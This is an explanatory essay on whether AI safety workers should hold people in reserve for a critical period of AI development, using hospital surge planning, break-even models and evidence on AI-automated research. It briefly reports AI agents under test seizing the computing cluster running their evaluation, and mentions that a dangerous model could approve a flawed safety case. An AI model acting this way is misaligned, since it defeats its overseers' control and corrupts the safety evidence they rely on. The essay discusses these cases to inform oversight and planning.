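# Holding human surge capacity in reserve for a critical period of AI development

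## What is surge capacity, and what would count as a critical period?

Surge capacity is the ability to do much more skilled work than usual, at short notice and for a limited time. Hospitals plan for it because accidents and epidemics can fill their wards suddenly. In recent years, some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have asked whether their field needs it too. They expect a critical period, a limited stretch of AI development in which decisions and safety work have unusually large effects. Forum writers often call it "crunch time". Anyone who expects such a period has a reason to consider deliberately holding back some people, working time or prepared projects as a reserve for later use. The case for a reserve depends on the belief that an hour of work will be worth more during the critical period than it is today, which not everyone accepts.

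### Beds and nurses

ASPR TRACIE's *Surge Concepts*, a guide for hospitals from the US health department, lists four things a hospital needs before it can take in many more patients: space, staff, supplies, and systems to coordinate them. Money can buy space and supplies fairly quickly. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Italian government funded an increase in intensive care beds from 5,300 to 11,060. But according to *Strengthening the ICUs' human resource-related responses to Covid-19*, a review of the pandemic's first year, trained health workers cannot be produced suddenly, as beds and ventilators can, and they cannot work at full intensity for long.

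*Adapting hospital capacity to meet changing demands during the COVID-19 pandemic* calculates that, with the recommended staffing ratios and no emergency measures, critical care units in England could have taken at most 327 Covid patients on top of the patients they already had. At the peak there were 3,100. The country had enough ventilators and senior doctors for all of them, but nurses would have run short first, then beds and junior doctors. On ordinary wards, only beds were lacking.

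England also built temporary "Nightingale" hospitals. According to The King's Fund (2021), a health policy think tank, the largest reportedly had 4,000 planned beds and would have needed 16,000 staff when full, more than all but two of the country's existing hospital organizations employed. The health service had entered the pandemic with 100,000 vacancies. The Department of Health and Social Care denied at the time that nurses were short, answering in *Response to media reports on NHS Nightingale* (2020) that London's existing hospitals still had room for every patient and that critical care nurses from across the city had trained for the new site. Both accounts can be right, because the new hospitals had enough nurses while they were mostly empty, but filling them would have meant taking nurses from wards that also needed them.

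Hospital practice also illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss reserves. ASPR TRACIE advises that emergency, surgical and critical care staff should return to work automatically when a hospital declares a mass casualty incident. The declaration is a trigger, a condition stated in advance that starts a call-up. "Call-up" means both the decision to activate a reserve and the act of doing so. Some staff will not arrive, because they have children to look after or no transport. Turnout is the share of people on the list who are at work on the task within the time needed. Others will arrive to work in an unfamiliar unit. Readiness is how well they can do the work on arrival, compared with people who do it every day. Hospitals try to raise it with orientation and checklists, or by having one intensive care nurse supervise several nurses from less acute wards.

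According to the guide, hospitals should also send surplus staff home promptly so that the next shifts are not short-staffed. This avoids drawing down the reserve, which means using up part of it that takes time to rebuild, such as energy, goodwill, leave or money. In the AI case, a false alarm is a call-up, or a warning that would justify one, when the critical period has not come. It draws down the reserve without any benefit.

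### Four forms of human reserve

A foundation can save money for later, but a researcher can't save an unused working hour for next year. A human reserve always stores something else: energy, a promise, a job that can wait, or a plan. Which of these it stores largely determines who bears the burden of maintaining it and how soon it yields any work.

One form of surge capacity is the energy of rested senior staff. An experienced researcher or manager works shorter hours or takes a long leave in order to work much harder later. The employer pays a full salary for less output, or the person goes without pay, and the field loses the work they would have done in the meantime. No other reserve can be used faster, because these people know the systems and their colleagues, already have access, and can begin the same day. But there are few of them, they tire, and it is far from clear that rest taken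 this year would still help in two years.

A reserve of part-time and dormant experts takes little capacity out of use until they are called up. A reservist has another main occupation, such as academia or consulting, and has agreed to switch to emergency work when asked. The sponsor pays for a coordinator, some exercises and perhaps a retainer, while the reservist's usual employer bears the larger burden after the call-up. In *Case for emergency response teams*, Kulveit and Gavin Leech (2022) preferred this arrangement to a permanent team because the people they most wanted would give up too much by waiting in reserve full-time. Reservists in ALERT, the body they proposed, were to be free at two days' notice, but arranging contracts, security checks and access to a company's models may take much longer.

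Slack is staff time or money beyond what an organization's current workload needs. It usually takes the form of a person whose current work can wait, rather than someone idle. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people found that grants from its foundation would not arrive, or feared having to give them back. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, put out an emergency call for proposals. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had never made a grant before, but she made 50 in about six weeks, as she recalled in an interview that the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours published in February 2026. Her employer had in effect paid for this reserve for years through her salary, because she wrote long reports that she could set aside. An organization can use this kind of slack within days, since nobody has to recruit or vet anyone. Its weakness is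 lack of preparation, and Cotra remembered having to decide too quickly to look far into any one grant.

Unlike the other three reserves, a prepared project consists of groundwork rather than people. Before a call-up, its organizers divide the research into tasks that a newcomer can pick up, set up a legal body that can hire, and keep more managers than the present work requires. Kulveit and Leech call this "structural reserves". They had run a research and advisory effort during the pandemic, and its biggest shortage was often of project managers who also understood research. A funder has to pay for such groundwork in advance and has little to show for the money until a call-up. The groundwork adds no labour when the call-up comes, but it can make fifty newcomers useful in their first week, which they would otherwise spend finding out what to do.

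### Early statements of the idea

In 2021 Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, considered a claim he sometimes heard, that most work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) would happen in the final few years before the deadline. If so, he reasoned, the main job in 2021 was to equip whoever would be working on the problem in those years. He called this period of a few months to a few years "final crunch time", because other people already used "crunch time" for the whole century.

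Tyre offered what he labelled a brainstorm. He expected the work itself to change. Alignment research in 2021 was mostly abstract because researchers lacked powerful systems to study, but in the final stretch it might consist of fast experiments on systems close to the dangerous ones. Researchers would therefore need positions from which their results could reach those systems, and some practice working that way. He suggested rehearsing by working for a week or a month each year without regard to cost. He also wanted people to find out beforehand how much rest gives them the highest output, because the high stakes would tempt them to work past the point where extra hours do harm.

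Nearly all of this concerns people already in the field. In the replies, one reader proposed a dormant reserve, a network of people for whom alignment is not worth their time now but would become their main occupation once someone declared crunch time. Another reader asked who would declare it and on what grounds, and feared that without an answer agreed in advance, the argument over whether to act could use up far too much of the time available.

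Jan Kulveit's *Hinges and crises* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, the "hinge of history". The EA Forum's *Hinge of history* entry defines this as a time when humanity has disproportionate influence over the long-term future. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the next few centuries were such a time, while MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued that they are not. Kulveit, who had left AI alignment for a year to work on Covid, accepted Parfit's claim for the sake of argument and asked how the influence would be distributed over time. He thought it would probably be uneven, with much of it concentrated in particular decades, years or even months, some of which would look like crises to the people living through them. The case for an AI reserve requires only that influence be uneven over the next several years, even if Parfit's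 broader claim is wrong.

Kulveit then sorted actions by how long it takes to observe a situation, work out what it means, decide and act. He wrote that people concerned with the long-term future had become good at doing this over years and decades, by writing books or building a research field, but had hardly developed the skills to do it in months, weeks or days. What people can do in a crisis depends on what they have prepared, such as a policy proposal that is already written or a team of experts able to advise.

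Kulveit took Covid as a model for AI crises that unfold over weeks or years, are at least partly visible, and give governments some role. He conceded that it would teach little about an AI that breaks out within hours. One commenter thought the hours-long case was more likely: a researcher runs some new code, performance figures climb, and the world looks normal until everything is over. Kulveit gave that scenario less weight and described others, including one in which a narrow hacking system causes a major disaster and the world reacts. The disagreement matters because no form of human reserve could act in the commenter's scenario.

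### Three things a critical period may mean

Writers who agree that crunch time is coming can still have different events in mind. Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023) places it "shortly before critical models are deployed", so it ends when a company puts a dangerous system to use. Work done in this period may count for more because researchers can examine the system, or something very like it, and the company can do the extra work needed to make that particular system safe. Rising attention also brings more people into the field, so each additional person may matter less. Stein-Perlman concluded that the period is roughly more valuable than the time before it, though how much more is unclear even for a single goal. Its value also depends heavily on whether anyone realizes that deployment is near. The period would last months, and the most useful people would be those already inside the company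 or with access to its models, which favours keeping senior staff rested and leaving slack inside the company.

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the period in which AI automates AI research. By default, she expects it to take about 12 months from there to reach a superintelligence that humans cannot control, though she also mentioned a possible two-year window, according to Wiblin's summary of the same interview. Her plan is to direct much of that period's AI labour toward safety and defence. This requires that people can notice the period approaching and that it lasts at least six months or a year. She said the plan would fail if the change took days or weeks. She does not think the period has a precise starting point, and she warned against waiting for it to begin before doing anything.

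GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) describes how automating AI R&D might compress years of progress into months or less. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These systems would then help build better successors.

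If the critical period lasted a year, senior staff who began at full effort would be exhausted well before the end, but there would be time to bring in part-time experts over several weeks and to staff projects prepared in advance. Cotra would like society to stretch the transition to ten years or more. Over that long, an organization would need ordinary hiring more than a reserve.

In the remaining sense, a critical period is an acute incident that governments must respond to. GovAI asks policymakers for emergency response plans for major AI-driven cyber or biological incidents, labour market disruption, geopolitical instability, and loss of control over highly capable systems. The first decisions in a cyber attack or an AI system's escape must be made within days. Only people already in government, or whose paperwork is complete before the event, can help with those decisions. A reserve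 that takes three weeks to assemble would be too late, even if it were well suited to the automation of research. A government might also face several incidents, some long before any dangerous deployment, and each would deplete the same pool of people.

### Has it begun?

In 2026 some people hold that the critical period is already here. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, said that crunch time "is arguably here now" in his introduction to *It's Crunch Time*, the podcast's rebroadcast of the Cotra interview. He cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reportedly found unknown security flaws in every major operating system, and forecasts Cotra made in January that were starting to come true within a couple of months. The campaign group PauseAI went further in *Into the endgame*, saying it expected loss of control or a large-scale catastrophe with the next generation of systems.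 Forum writers were already declaring that the critical period had arrived early in 2025.

There is substantial evidence on the second meaning, the automation of research. Anthropic reported, in a figure cited by GovAI, that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Most of the work was still under closer human direction, so one could reasonably call this either the start of the critical period or the approach to it. People who think the period has begun should be using their reserves, and have little reason to build new ones that take years to mature.

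Others expect no distinct critical period. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan regards AI as a "normal technology", whose effects arrive slowly because people and organizations take time to change how they work. O'Reilly reports that he thinks this would also be true of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity. If he is right, senior researchers who rest now to prepare for an intelligence explosion are wasting good years. A government would still want people it could call within days, since a normal technology can also cause an emergency.

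## Why hold people back instead of putting everyone to work now?

Work on AI risk is short of people, so holding some back needs a good reason. The usual one is that an hour of work will achieve more during the critical period than it does now. Critics answer that early work makes later work easier and brings in more people, and that the critical period may arrive before anyone notices. The two sides often have different people and different kinds of work in mind, and how much is lost by waiting depends heavily on both.

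### What improves by waiting

The basic reason for waiting is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. The philosopher Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the danger lay in another part of AI, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

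Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* gives several reasons why working later has an advantage. Near the end, AI models are powerful enough to speed up safety research. Researchers can see more clearly what the dangerous models will look like and choose projects accordingly, and policy workers may be able to do the same. Governments and companies know more about the risk and are trying to act on it. But the field is also more crowded by then, and the world may be changing so fast that it is hard to follow.

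Stein-Perlman was writing about extra calendar time, not saved labour. Slowing AI today mostly doesn't use up the chance to slow it later, since a policy that works now makes similar policies more likely in future. The exception is a leading company's head start over its rivals, which the company can give up only once. Labour is like that head start, because a researcher can use each working hour only once.

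Another reason to wait is that tools are improving. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, a 2025 forum post, borrows the "wait calculation" from space travel, in which a probe launched later overtakes one launched today if engines improve fast enough. Because AI had become much better at implementing research, the post's author resolved not to start any bigger project without a clear reason to do it now. This is a reason to reorder one's work rather than to be idle. The post also names work that shouldn't wait, such as influencing policy discussions and introducing research agendas, because ideas take time to spread.

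Decision-makers' attention is harder to predict than the quality of tools. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the AI race could destroy humanity. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings since 2023, and the essay offers only guesses about why Coxon's reached the national news. Bernie Sanders began drafting a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. A policy expert could have done much more in those weeks than in the same number of weeks a few years earlier, but could hardly have predicted when they would come.

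By late 2026, several of the conditions people were waiting for have arrived, including real systems to study. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) analysed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. People who held back because they lacked real systems to study or an audience no longer have that reason to wait.

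The remaining argument for waiting is that conditions will be even better in six months or a year. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, thinks critical windows probably have no sharp start or end, and that effort matters more the closer AI development gets to a dangerous capability. If so, someone waiting for the best moment will keep waiting, because the next month will always look better, until no time is left.

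### Why early work may be worth more

Ord's essay gives equal space to the reasons for working early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more from changing course sooner. People and organizations that improve their skills early have longer to use them. Early recruits bring in further recruits, and Ord thought an hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in many stages, each building on the last, and adding people at the end can't shorten those stages much. He was least sure of this last point because the business examples he knew of spanned a couple of years at most.

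He guessed that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much early on. He therefore advised spending the next decade, which ended in 2024, mainly on these things and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards.

Ord's two tenfold guesses were about a danger he placed 25 to 35 years away. Both factors should shrink as the danger approaches, and may be small when it is only a year away. A student recruited in 2026 may not finish training before a critical period in 2028, so waiting loses less compounding. It also gains less, because researchers in 2026 can foresee the systems of 2028 much better than Ord could in 2014.

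Cotton-Barratt gave the case for early work a mathematical form. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Doubling the effort then adds the same amount each time, and one extra hour is worth less the more work there will be altogether. If AI arrives early, the total will be small and each hour will count for more. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S, for "soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that (L, for "later"):

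value of S ÷ value of L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work is to it, and r is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. Between five and eight colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed how the two scenarios compare on each. The median ratios were 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r, which made an hour aimed at the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable, even though they thought that scenario much less likely. In a second model, where work attracts more work, an hour aimed at the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable. The guesses varied widely, with those for r ranging from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the result.

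His basic point, which does not depend on those figures, is that many people will be able to work on a danger that comes late, but only those available now can work on one that comes early. By "soon" he means any time up to 2035, which covers most of the critical periods that people now plan for.

The model also bears on Stein-Perlman's worry about crowding. It adds all research hours, early or late, into one total, so a crowd at the end reduces the value of early and late research equally. The two differ in value only because one may be more relevant. Crowding affects influence differently, because a minister in a crisis can listen to only a few advisers, and a newcomer then competes with everyone else who has just become interested.

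Working now also trains people for the critical period. Some researchers run experiments that they consider weak stand-ins for experiments on dangerous systems, because they expect the tools and experience to save scarce hours later. Critics fear that people will draw false lessons from these stand-ins. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* raises the possibility that AI multiplies a researcher's skill rather than adding a fixed amount of work. If so, expertise built today becomes more valuable as AI improves.

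According to Wiblin's summary of her advice, Cotra would spend the period before crunch time on things that inherently take long to prepare. People who follow this advice stay busy until then and postpone only what they can do quickly.

### Missing the period altogether

Someone who waits may also wait too long. In the November 2026 podcast episode *It's still up to us in 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez asked listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She cited a calculation by Claire Zabel, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If there is one year left, and it takes three months to learn the field, find a role and get up to speed, nine useful months remain. Waiting one month reduces that to eight, a loss of about 11%.

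The calculation is correct for a person who starts from nothing, and it is a strong argument against an untrained reserve. But if a reservist has learned the field in her evenings and already agreed on a role, the three months shrink to perhaps two weeks, and she can keep her other job for longer without losing as much. Rodriguez would still object that safety organizations can't find enough suitable people today, and that she could be filling a vacancy.

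The risk of missing the period is greatest for people whose plan depends on a particular date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, and equally bad if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. A reserve can likewise fail by being half-built when the period starts or by losing its members' goodwill while they wait.

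### Are short timelines higher-leverage?

Much of the enthusiasm for preparing now comes from a belief that people can do the most good if advanced AI arrives very soon. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this belief. It defines leverage as the expected good a given strategy would do if a scenario came true, regardless of how likely the scenario is. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

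With more time, the field can gain money, researchers and knowledge of the problem, and people can found organizations. The effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field comes, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. But governments and other funders will also take up the problem in the meantime, which leaves fewer excellent opportunities.

The authors add that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, a consideration they think others have neglected. They estimate that, if there is no takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. They describe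 some of the inputs as "illegible guesses" and admit that on another day they could have ranked the scenarios differently.

They conclude that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should plausibly focus on short timelines, while funders should aim for dates closer to 2035. In the 2027 scenario there would be plenty of money but too few people, since newcomers would have little time to learn the work.

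Forethought's argument counts against resting experienced people now, because in the 2027 scenario their present work is the most valuable they will do. It is a much weaker argument against reserves in general, because it compares one scenario with another, while the case for a reserve depends on how early and late hours compare within the same scenario. If automation comes in 2035, an hour of work in 2034 may still be worth several hours in 2026. A prepared reserve could also relieve the shortage of trained newcomers that Forethought expects in the 2027 scenario.

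### A break-even calculation

A simple model can show how much more valuable later work has to be to justify holding people back. The model covers one hour of held-back work and measures everything in hours of ordinary safety work today.

- p is the chance that the critical period comes and that people recognize it in time.
- s is the share of the held-back effort that is usable then, which is turnout multiplied by readiness.
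- m is the value of an hour of work in the critical period, compared with an hour now.
- c is the value of the work given up, including whatever would have grown out of it.

Holding back pays if p × s × m is greater than c. Put differently, m must exceed c ÷ (p × s).

Suppose p is 0.5, turnout is 60% and readiness is 80%. Then s is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and p × s is 0.24, so four hours in reserve yield, on average, about one hour of full-quality work in the critical period. If the work given up has no further effects, c is 1 and m must exceed about 4.2. If compounding raises c to 1.5, m must exceed 6.25.

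These thresholds depend heavily on p and s. With c at 1, an optimist who puts p at 0.8 and s at 0.9 needs an m of only 1.4, while a pessimist who puts p at 0.2 and keeps s at 0.48 needs an m above 10.

The largest differences come from c. If 50 reservists from outside the field each promise 500 hours, or about three months, the reserve has 25,000 promised hours. Their other jobs contribute nothing to AI safety, so the field gives up only the time of one full-time coordinator, about 1,800 hours a year. For each promised hour, c is 0.07, and m must exceed 0.3. The reserve would therefore be worthwhile even if an hour in the critical period were worth less than an hour today. The coordinator's hours add up during the wait, so after three years m must exceed 0.9.

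At the other extreme is a full-time safety researcher who takes a year off to rest. She would have worked during the critical period anyway, so the year off gains only the hours she can add to her normal week. If she gives up 1,840 hours and the rest lets her work 60 hours a week instead of 40 for six months, she gains 520 hours and gives up about 3.5 hours for each one. Her turnout and readiness are close to perfect, so s is about 1, but m must still exceed 7.1, or 10.6 with compounding. If four weeks of leave had the same effect, m would need to exceed only 0.6. These figures assume that rest has a lasting effect. If it has none, the year off gains nothing at any value of m.

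| What is held back (p = 0.5) | c | s | m must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 outside reservists, one year of upkeep | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| The same reservists, three years of upkeep | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Safety work, hour for hour | 1 | 0.48 | 4.2 |
| The same, with compounding | 1.5 | 0.48 | 6.25 |
| A full-time safety researcher, idle for a year | 3.5 | 1 | 7.1 |
| The same, with compounding | 5.3 | 1 | 10.6 |

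The low figures for outside reservists hold only if those people would otherwise have stayed outside the field. If someone who was ready to switch careers joins a reserve instead, the field loses a full-time worker and c goes back to 1 or more. Mathematicians are a current example. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* (2026) announced that Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman was founding an institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and have 30 to 100 by September 2027. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days after the first conversation. A mathematician who would accept one of these jobs is probably more useful there than in a reserve. A reserve makes sense for colleagues who would refuse such a job but would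 come for three months in an emergency.

The model also leaves out how much the reservists' other work benefits everyone else. A reply to Tyre's post *How do we prepare for final crunch time* mentions BioNTech, which was working on cancer before it developed a Covid vaccine. The switch took some effort away from cancer research, a loss that would not appear in a model that counted only vaccine research.

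### Which numbers rest on evidence?

The best-supported input is s, because other fields have called up reserves and recorded how many people came. Their figures may not apply to AI, but they limit what a planner can reasonably assume. The turnout and readiness figures in the examples above are only illustrative.

Forecasts relevant to p have changed quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the effect of a November report by the research group METR, four of whose researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. Mowshowitz, writing after the METR report, put the chance of an AI in 2027 that can fully automate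 AI research somewhat below 50%. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months. These forecasts cover only whether the period comes. To get p, that chance has to be multiplied by the chance of recognizing the period in time, for which there is hardly any evidence. If the period has a 0.8 chance of coming, and a 0.6 chance of being recognized in time if it does, p is 0.48.

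The value of c depends on the mix of work people do. Growth of 15% a year, which is within Forethought's historical range, turns 1 into about 1.5 after three years. But that range describes how fast a community grew, and an extra hour of research may not make it grow faster. For a person who recruits or trains others, c could be far above 1.5, and Ord's guess of ten would rule out holding back under nearly any assumptions.

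Nobody has measured m. Ord's guess implies a value above ten, but he was comparing work decades apart, so that value is probably too high for a period expected within a year or two. Planners can still rank their options without knowing m. If m is 2, outside reservists are the only option in the table worth having. If m is 5, postponing some work that doesn't compound can also be justified. Keeping a full-time researcher idle for a year is worthwhile only if m is above 7, and that threshold relies on a generous assumption about the benefits of rest.

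Research on money points to a similar mix of working now and keeping a little for later. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a funder who wants to maximize the chance that advanced AI goes well. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. They then added a "fire alarm" that tells the funder when the AI will arrive. Spending 10% of the money in the six months after the alarm made the plan 36% more valuable than having no alarm, and spending 20% over a year made it 56% more valuable. To their surprise, the prospect of an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand. The case for using people now is stronger than these figures suggest, because the modelled alarm is never false and because unspent money earns interest,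 unlike unused working hours.

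## What would people still be needed for when AI does much of the research?

AI systems may supply most of the research labour in the critical period, a possibility the break-even calculation left out. If they do, a few hundred extra people will hardly change the total, which could undo the case for a human reserve. A company would have little reason to wait three weeks for fifty academics if it could start another ten thousand AI agents in an afternoon.

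### How much of the work AI does already

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and that engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. The prospectus does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, nor does it give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human corrections.

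Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research work beyond coding, using a scale that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. Anthropic estimates that the share of work Claude "leads", or does at AL4, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5, where the system would also find the problem, decide what to do about it and put the solution to use.

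METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also describes people as remaining in control. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

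A discussion under a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, shows why automating one part of research may speed up the whole by much less. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on everything else, and more of one can't make up for less of the other. Even if coding took no time, she could only double her output, because the other half would take just as long. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so it evidently still finds uses for people, although many of them presumably don't do research.

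### The additive and multiplicative models

Whether extra people matter depends on how their work combines with the AI's. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it makes no difference who does it. In the multiplicative model, people supervise AI researchers, and the limit on progress is how well people can direct the work and judge the results.

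Suppose 100 safety researchers each produce one unit of research a week, and 20 reservists join them. Without AI, the reservists raise weekly output from 100 units to 120, or by 20%. Suppose instead that AI brings weekly output to 10,000 units before the reservists join. In the additive model, AI systems produce 9,900 of those units on their own, so the reservists raise the total to 10,020, or by 0.2%. In the multiplicative model, each of the 100 researchers directs agents that produce 100 units. Twenty more people who direct agents equally well raise the total to 12,000, again by 20%. Training the original 100 to get 20% more research from their agents would have the same effect.

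The two models give different values for m, the value of an hour in the critical period compared with an hour now. In the additive model an hour of human research adds one unit at any time, so m is 1. In the break-even table, that justifies only a cheap list of outside reservists. In the multiplicative model m could be as high as 100, but researchers in late 2026 already direct agents, which lowers it. If one of them gets 10 units out of an hour today, m is 10, which still exceeds every threshold in the table except the highest. This value also depends on computing power being plentiful. If it is scarce, a new supervisor takes agents from a colleague, and the field gains only if the newcomer has better judgment than that colleague.

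Some evidence supports the multiplicative model. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the planning decisions, and those who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. One reader of the forum post said they got value from language models only on topics they almost understood already, because on other topics the convincing wrong answers were too hard to spot. This reader suggested that the multiplier is negative for some people.

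Another reader doubted that a shortage of supervisors would hold research back for long. This reader expected a lack of oversight methods, such as ways to monitor an AI's reasoning, to limit research more, because nobody can safely use the more powerful models without them. AI is also getting better at directing research. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The multiplicative model probably describes 2026 better than the additive one, but for the technical side of research it may not hold for more than a year or two.

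### Tasks where people may remain the bottleneck

Some tasks may stay slow however many AI agents a company runs. A few need people because nobody can yet trust AI to do them, which better oversight methods could fix. The rest involve decisions that only count if a person with the right authority makes them, so they would still need people even if AI became more capable.

Judging whether safety evidence is sound depends mostly on trust. An AI system can check the statistics in a company's safety case, but a dangerous model would have a reason to approve a flawed case. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk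 from the company's July models was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Much of the evidence for the accompanying assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

The verdict also has to convince others. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra doubted that a government office of 10 or even 50 people could interpret such data quickly enough and then get anyone to listen. She wanted many outside experts to examine the data. She thought it would be very powerful if a known sceptic such as Narayanan looked at the figures and changed his mind.

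Reviewing claims that are hard to check will probably take up more and more human time. Cotra expects AI to be best at work that gives quick feedback, such as code that either runs or fails. Training a model to write a policy paper that looks good to a reader is fairly easy, and much easier than training it to carry out a year-long plan. Reviewers may therefore face many persuasive proposals whose flaws would take months to show. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring already flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Cotra said that people hold up the work if they check everything, but give the AI systems the power to take over if they don't.

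People would still be needed to exercise authority over whether to stop or continue. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in this one. A computer can record when a model reaches the limit, but whether the company has reached its milestone is open to argument, and the people who decide will be under pressure to say yes. Kaplan also wrote that recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided, which rules out leaving this decision to the models.

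Dealing with governments will also remain slow. Cotra said AI might work out an agreement that suits both the United States and China, and a way to enforce it, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, agree to it and ratify it. She added that red tape makes it harder for governments than for industry to adopt AI, so officials may have to follow events with worse tools than the companies they regulate.

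Finally, someone has to be accountable for decisions. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee would usually propose a grant to a manager, who had to persuade someone more senior, and a proposal could pass through two to four layers of approval. Cotra pointed out that nobody would trust the junior employee to decide on a billion dollars, so the organization would need a different process for grants of that size. AI could write the whole assessment, but a person would still have to answer for the decision. A board can dismiss a director and voters can remove a minister, but no comparable sanction exists for an AI agent.

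### Cotra's plan for AI labour

People also have to choose what to use AI labour for, and Cotra's plan for the critical period depends on that choice. She expects that, by default, almost all of it will go into making AI more capable. A complete pause would reduce that share to zero. She is interested in the options between these extremes, and in what the AI systems would do instead. They could work on aligning the next generation of models, find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, develop defences against pandemics, and help people negotiate and make better collective decisions. If AI were bad at some of these tasks, companies could use its skill at AI research to make it better at them.

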